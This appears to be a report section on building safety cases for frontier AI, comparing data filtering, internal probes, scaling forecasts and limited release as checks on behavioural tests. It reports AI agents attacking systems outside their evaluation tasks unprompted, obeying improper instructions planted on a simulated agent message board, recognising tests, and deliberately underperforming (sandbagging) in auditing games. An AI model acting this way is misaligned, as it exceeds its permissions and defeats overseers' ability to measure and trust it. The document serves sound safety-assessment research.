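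The tests for experts also use tasks that differ from the harmful activity they represent. One asks the model to predict how existing viruses interact with cells, using results from minimal-risk experiments that academic researchers had already done. OpenAI acknowledges that this task is less relevant to a threat than the design problem it stands for. A safe substitute is sensible, but every result then depends on the link between the substitute and the real activity.

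In Goemans and colleagues' template, the claim about cyber risk is one part of a larger safety case. The larger case also needs a claim that developers have identified every major type of risk, and that risks which are acceptable separately do not add up to an unacceptable one. This claim is outside the template's scope. The template covers attacks by people using the model and leaves loss of control over the model to a separate safety case.

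In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while attempting difficult hacking problems in an evaluation. Nobody had asked them to, so the incident did not fit the usual scenario of a malicious user.

OpenAI later built new evaluations based on what it had learned. One tests whether a model working on a hard problem will attack nearby systems outside the task. Another tests whether a model will follow improper instructions it finds on a simulated message board for agents. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples, while Astra never did.

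The UK AI Security Institute also created a test in response to real attacks by AI models on open-source software projects. In simulations where the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so these rates may not apply to real systems.

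These evaluations measure what a model tends to do, while an inability argument is about what it can do. They are still evidence that a list of scenarios can be incomplete, because the evaluators added these situations only after similar ones had occurred.

With Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

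A missing scenario biases every leg towards "unable", since neither a test nor a trial can reveal an ability that nobody looked for. Red teamers who are free to depart from the list offer some protection. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends bringing in challengers from outside the company because developers have blind spots about their own systems. An unrealistic scenario could make a harmless ability look dangerous, which might delay a release unnecessarily but would not support a false claim of safety.

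### Will people use the model that the testers examined?

Users usually reach a model through a product, whose settings, tools and memory may differ from those in the tests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, on the public version of the puzzle games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with two settings that OpenAI already used in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex.

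Like the better harness for Astra, these settings kept the model's reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. The lower score therefore accurately measured a set-up that users of those two products did not have. If a developer had left a safety margin for scores to double after release, the higher score would already have exceeded it, without any change to the model.

OpenAI found the cause because the low score puzzled its staff. A low score on a dangerous-capability test is what the developer hopes for, so it may not prompt the same search.

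Products also change after the tests. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026 and added an appendix on 29 September about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The original test results predate that appendix. OpenAI had said that longer runs and different supporting software, among other things, could bring out more ability than its tests had shown, and an always-on agent could provide both.

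Outside evaluators often work with an unfinished model as well. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and SecureBio also tested pre-release versions. Their results apply to the released model only if nothing important changed afterwards.

Changes made after testing usually make the legs err towards "unable", because new tools and further training tend to add abilities. Additional safety training can have the opposite effect if it makes the released model refuse requests that the tested version would have answered. Either change affects automated tests, red teaming and uplift trials together, because all three were run on the earlier version.

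## What would independent legs look like for an AI model?

The most useful second leg for an AI model would still hold if the weakest assumption behind the first leg, the developer's tests, were false. A developer can design one by identifying that assumption and then looking for an argument that doesn't need it. This follows from the earlier formulas, in which a second leg raises confidence only in cases where the first leg's assumptions are false and the second leg's are true.

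Automated tests, red teaming and uplift trials are all behavioural tests, because they judge a model by what it does when somebody uses it. Their most doubtful assumptions are that the testers elicited the model's full ability and that the model tried. If either is false, all these tests tend to underestimate what the model can do. A second leg should therefore rest on something other than the model's performance in a test. The four candidates are what went into the model, what is inside it, forecasts based on weaker models, and experience after a limited release.

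### What went into the model

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. If developers remove text about a dangerous subject from the training data beforehand, they can argue that the model lacks the knowledge because it had no chance to learn it. That argument doesn't depend on how well anyone prompts the finished model, or on whether the model performs as well as it can when tested.

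In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained one model on unfiltered text and others on text without material related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents in the final stage of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

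On the usual multiple-choice test of this knowledge, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably drop.

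They then tried to teach the filtered models the removed subject. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, or short pieces of text, about the subject. A hidden ability should return quickly, whereas a model has to be taught what it never learned, so the speed of relearning can help a safety case distinguish concealment from ignorance in a way that an ordinary test score cannot.

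Later work has made removal more thorough. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their largest filtered model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both reductions were greater for larger models.

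Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also trained a model against the unwanted knowledge during pretraining. Their one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered model.

#### When users supply the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues also gave their models an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions, each with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they could still use knowledge that filtering had removed once it was supplied, so a model with a search tool could look it up. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, stopped models from using the supplied information. But no model withstood retraining combined with the open-book test.

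How much this gap matters depends on the claim. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the information with a search tool gets little extra help from the model. This is somewhat reassuring about novices, but less so about expert teams, who would bring the right papers themselves and want help reasoning about them. Data removal is therefore a better second leg for a claim about novices than for one about experts who want to create new threats.

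#### What data removal takes for granted

The argument depends on the filter having caught the relevant text. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), developers who filter must either let some dangerous content through or remove useful content with it. The paper proposes confining the dangerous knowledge to certain parameters during training, then erasing those parameters. This method removed the knowledge better than filtering did when some of the text was wrongly labelled.

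A model can learn from small leftovers in its training data. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early language model that learned basic French from scraps of French in English documents. A model may even infer a fact that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities, and the model could then identify the city as Paris.

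Filtering also suits some claims better than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Filtering would probably do little to support a claim about cyberattacks, because finding a flaw in software takes the same programming skill that developers want their models to have.

Results from specialised biological models are less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. Retraining even the largest model on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing. They estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the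 filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' model for less than $100. This is mainly a problem for models that anyone can download and retrain.

Data removal still shares an assumption with behavioural tests, because developers use the same ideas about what is dangerous to decide what to filter and what to test. O'Brien and colleagues took their filter terms from documents published with the benchmark that supplied their test questions. A subject missing from the benchmark could therefore have escaped both the filter and the test.

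If developers judge the filter only by questioning the finished model, they may bring back the other assumptions too. They can avoid this by having experts search the filtered text for anything the filter missed, but an assessor would need to see the results. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that the leading developers who mentioned filtering had not said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged whether the filtering worked.

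### What is inside the model

As a model processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can record these numbers and fit a simple formula, called a linear probe, that predicts something from them. If the probe works on new cases, the numbers contain information about what the probe predicts, even if the model's output doesn't reveal it.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences. Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Wei and colleagues measured how well the model ranked the effects of mutations in human viruses, on a scale where 0 means no relationship with laboratory results and 1 means perfect agreement.

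Evo 2's outputs scored 0.034, close to zero. Probes of its hidden layers scored 0.15 to 0.16 on a closely related set of mutations, about the same as a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. An assessor who saw only the outputs would have overestimated how well the filtering had worked.

However, the probe also learned from examples, 5,600 mutations with known effects. Wei and colleagues repeated the exercise on an ordinary language model that had not been trained on genetic sequences. Evo 2's best score of 0.16 was 52.8% higher than the language model's, which was about 0.10. Much of the 0.16 may therefore reflect what the probe learned from its examples. Wei and colleagues also describe the correlation as modest and do not think Evo 2's present abilities are easy to misuse.

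An inability argument depends on the probe finding nothing, which is the main difficulty for a safety case. A failed probe is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because the model may store it in a form that a simple formula can't read. Before relying on that result, researchers would have to show that the same kind of probe finds the knowledge in similar models known to have it.

Internal measurement, such as probing, doesn't require the model to give its best answer, so it can still work under some kinds of underperformance. But it depends on the inputs researchers choose. The probe and the behavioural test will both miss relevant knowledge that those inputs don't call up, and harms that nobody thought of.

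### Forecasts from weaker models

Developers can also estimate what a large model should be able to do before they test it. They train a series of smaller models, plot their scores against the computing power used in training, and extend the curve. If the large model's predicted score is well below a dangerous level, that supports the claim that the model is incapable.

Forecasting a large model's score from the scores of smaller models helps detect deliberate underperformance, because weaker models are less likely to recognise a test or to have a reason to fail it. If the smaller models performed as well as they could and the large model held back, its score would fall below the forecast, which would give the developer a reason to investigate.

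Rathi and Radford's experiments show both the promise of the method and an obstacle to it. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the models' errors in predicting text fell predictably as computing increased. But the smaller models did too poorly on medical exam questions for the results to be informative, so the researchers used those questions only with the largest. A forecaster would have had a smooth curve for predicting text but almost no data about passing the exam, which is closer to the ability a safety case is about.

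Some effects can also appear only in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well their protein models ranked the effects of mutations, on a scale similar to Wei and colleagues'. Removing the viral data made no statistically significant difference to the scores for viral proteins in the three smallest models, which had up to 150 million parameters. It lowered the score by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion, so extrapolating from the three smallest models would have missed the effect.

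A forecast offers much less protection against poor elicitation. If developers test every small model with the same inadequate software, the whole curve will be too low, and the large model's low score will match the forecast. The forecast also uses the same test questions and harm scenarios as the behavioural leg. Its own main assumption is that the large model differs from the small ones only in scale, so a new training method could break the trend.

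### Experience after a limited release

A developer may give a limited group access to a model, watch for harm, and use the record to support a wider release. Bloomfield and Rushby note that assessors can combine their confidence in a claim with a failure-free period of early use to get a credible worst-case estimate of long-term reliability. For a reactor, even a few dozen demands met without failure can greatly improve that estimate.

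Demands on an AI model are harder to count. For a claim that the model can't help anyone build a weapon, a demand is an attempt to build one, which almost no users make. As a made-up example, suppose that 100,000 people use a model and one in 10,000 of them tries once to cause a certain kind of harm, for a total of ten attempts. If none succeeds, the success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. If the developer would notice only half of the successes, that limit rises to 52%. A large number of users may therefore provide little evidence about a rare attack.

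Users whom the developer has vetted for a limited release are also unlikely to resemble attackers. If the released model has safeguards, a clean record may show that the safeguards worked but provide little evidence about the model's underlying ability. And some harms take months to prepare or are too severe for the developer to wait and see whether they happen.

Release experience is most useful against poor elicitation and missing scenarios, because users connect the model to tools the testers did not have and try things nobody listed. Ordinary work may also look less like a test. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, showed evaluation awareness far less often in coding tasks from OpenAI's staff than in Apollo Research's tests.

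The table compares the four candidates. Each helps with a different weakness of behavioural tests, but none removes all the doubt about which harms to look for.

| Second leg | If testers elicited the ability poorly | If the model underperformed | If a harm scenario is missing | Main assumption of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data removal | Holds, if experts check the text directly | Holds, if experts check the text directly | Usually fails | The filter caught the relevant text |
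| Internal measurement | Partly holds | Partly holds | Fails | A probe would find the knowledge if it were there |
| Forecast | Fails if the small models had the same set-up | Holds if the small models tried | Fails | The trend continues |
| Limited release | Partly holds | Partly holds | Partly holds | Somebody would attempt the harm, and somebody would notice |

*Whether each leg would still support the claim if an assumption of the behavioural tests were false.*

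### How could anyone measure the dependence?

The table relies on judgement, but researchers could measure some of the dependence by building models with known hidden abilities, applying two detection methods to each, and counting how often both miss the same model. Knight and Leveson counted joint failures among programs in much the same way.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises at the UK AI Security Institute that come close to this. In the main exercise, one team supplied five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests. A second team had to find the underperforming models without knowing how many there were or how the first team had made them.

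The detection team spent 160 working hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts, and using probes meant to detect deception. It judged only one of the five models correctly. After another 80 hours, during which it was also allowed to train the models, it judged two of the five correctly.

The methods failed on different models. Of the two underperformers, code-named Cedar and Oak, Cedar did badly on most of the tests and Oak did badly on one.

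| Method | Cedar | Oak |
|---|---|---|
| Reading answers and varying prompts | Missed | Flagged |
| Probes of internal activity | Pointed to deception | Missed |
| Training on one correct answer | Detected | Would have raised the score by about 35 points, but the team ran out of time to try it |

Prompting and probes therefore never missed the same underperformer, as we would hope from two separate legs. But with only two underperformers, the rate of joint misses could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. Taylor and colleagues say the ten models in their two exercises are too few for any statistical guarantee.

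False alarms matter as much as misses. The team also gave each of the three honest models a probability above 90% of underperforming, largely because of the prompting results. A method that flags almost every model will rarely miss an underperformer, so a count of joint misses means little unless researchers also report how often each method flags an honest model.

#### What thirty models would show

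Suppose researchers built 30 models with hidden abilities and found no joint misses. If the true rate of joint misses were q, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − q)^30. This chance falls to 5% when q is 0.095, so the result is still compatible with a joint miss rate of nearly 10%. To rule out a rate of 1% or more by the same 5% standard, they would need 299 models without a joint miss.

Even the 10% figure overstates how informative the experiment is. An assessor needs to know how often the second method fails when the first has failed, and only the models that the first method missed provide evidence of that. If the first method missed six of the 30, the second could have caught all six and still miss up to 39% of such models. If the two methods were independent and the second missed 20% of models overall, it would be expected to miss 20% of these models too, so the experiment could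 not rule out a dependence that nearly doubled that rate.

Researchers could learn more from the same budget by first finding models that defeat the behavioural tests and then applying the second method to those. If the second method detected all of thirty such models, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate for them would be about 10% instead of 39%.

Planted cases may also not resemble natural ones, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. The underperformers in the exercises had been trained directly to do badly, so they didn't reason about it in writing. A model that learned to underperform on its own might leave more clues, or it might resist detection. Taylor and colleagues warn that the abilities of planted models may be easier to bring out than those of natural ones. If two methods both exploit something artificial about planted models, they will seem to cover each other's weaknesses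 better than they really do. Planting abilities in several ways and reporting the results separately would at least show how much the answer depends on the planting method.

### A weak leg that shares nothing

In the earlier example, two legs that shared an assumption left a doubt of 0.0595. Suppose both legs are behavioural tests, and the shared assumption is perhaps that the model tried. The probability that this assumption is false accounts for 0.05 of that doubt. The remaining 0.0095 is the probability that the assumption is true but both legs fail for separate reasons.

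The developer can now add a third behavioural test, which alone would leave a doubt of 0.145. Or it can add a much weaker leg, such as an inspection of the training data, which alone would leave a doubt of 0.3 but shares nothing with the tests.

| Third leg | Doubt if used alone | Doubt from the shared assumption | Other doubt | Total doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.05 | 0.0095 | 0.0595 |
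| Another behavioural test | 0.145 | 0.05 | 0.00095 | 0.051 |
| A weak but separate leg | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.00285 | 0.018 |

*Illustrative values.*

The weak leg leaves about a third as much doubt as the extra test, although it is only half as good by itself. The extra test can reduce only the 0.0095 part of the doubt, because it fails along with the other tests if the model did not try. The separate leg reduces both parts to 30%. In this example, a separate leg would be more useful than the extra test even if its own doubt were as high as 0.85.

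Given this calculation, developers should not reject data inspection or internal probes just because they are less convincing than a good set of tests. A regulator who asked only for the three strongest pieces of evidence would get three behavioural tests, which could share the same flaws.

### Would the money be better spent on one strong leg?

Building a second leg takes money and expert time that might be better spent on improving the first, depending on where the first leg's doubt comes from. In the notation used earlier, a is the doubt from having too little evidence, and p is the doubt about the assumptions. The table shows two legs with the same total doubt but the opposite mix of a and p. Its figures use the approximation that doubling a run of failure-free tests squares a.

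| Source of the doubt | Doubt now | After doubling the tests | After adding a separate leg with doubt 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly too little evidence (a = 0.2, p = 0.02) | 0.216 | 0.059 | 0.065 |
| Mostly the assumptions (a = 0.02, p = 0.2) | 0.216 | 0.200 | 0.065 |

*Illustrative values.*

In the first row, more testing is slightly better than a second leg and probably easier to arrange. The laboratory trial with novices is an example. It was too small to rule out a real benefit, so a larger trial would have been the obvious next step. In the second row, doubling the tests adds almost no confidence. A developer whose model has already failed thousands of automated questions is probably closer to the second row, because another thousand questions can't show whether the model was trying.

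### No leg is fully independent

The other objection is that the weak leg in the example could not exist, because every leg for an AI model shares something with the rest. All four candidates do share something, since the same company usually trains the model, filters the data, designs the probes and decides which harms to consider.

A leg can be worth adding even if it isn't fully independent. Suppose the weak leg has a doubt of 0.3 when the shared assumption is true, and is more likely to fail when the assumption is false.

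| Chance that the weak leg fails when the shared assumption is false | Total doubt |
|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | 0.018 |
| 60% | 0.033 |
| 90% | 0.048 |
| 100% | 0.053 |

*Illustrative values. A third behavioural test would leave a total doubt of 0.051.*

At 90%, the weak leg is barely separate, but it is still slightly better than a third test. The third test becomes the better choice only above about 96%. So developers don't need to prove that a leg is independent, but they need some evidence that it would sometimes hold when the test results are misleading. They should then state the remaining doubt in the safety case as an assumption that all the legs share, with its own estimate.

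### When the legs disagree

Separate legs are valuable partly because they will sometimes give different answers. In the auditing exercises, the detection team's probes pointed to deception in Cedar, while the prompts and transcripts showed nothing suspicious. The team gave the probes little weight because it found them hard to interpret and calibrate, and it concluded that Cedar was the only one of the five models fit to deploy.

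The team had reason to distrust the probes, which had also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives in other models. But even an unreliable warning should change an assessor's opinion. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an assessor sees a 5% chance that a model is underperforming, and that a probe flags 80% of underperformers and 10% of honest models. A warning raises the probability to about 30%. If the probe instead flags 40% of honest models, a warning raises it only to about 10%. The team therefore needed to know the probes' false alarm rate before deciding how much to trust them.

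When the two legs disagree, at least one of them usually depends on a false assumption, and the developer should find out which one rather than average the two answers. This takes a further test whose result depends on which explanation is right. For Cedar, that test was to train the model on a single correct answer. If the probes were wrong, the model's scores should have changed little. The scores rose sharply on many tests, and the team changed its mind.

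That test can mislead too. The same training raised one honest model's score on a set of science questions by 10 percentage points, and the team continued to suspect it. Taylor and colleagues found it easier to remove underperformance with this training than to prove that it had occurred. They recommend that developers train a model this way before relying on its test score, whether or not they suspect it of underperforming.

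Until the disagreement is resolved, the developer should not claim the confidence that two favourable legs would give, nor drop the unfavourable leg and rely on the other. ONR does not allow nuclear site operators to do that either. If a false assumption explains the disagreement, the developer should check whether any other leg depends on it.

The developer also should not adjust the probes until they agree with the test scores, or train the model until the probes stop giving warnings. Either would make the two legs agree, but their agreement would no longer be evidence that the model is safe. Taylor and colleagues barred the team that supplied the models from training them against internal detectors, so the probes remained a separate check.
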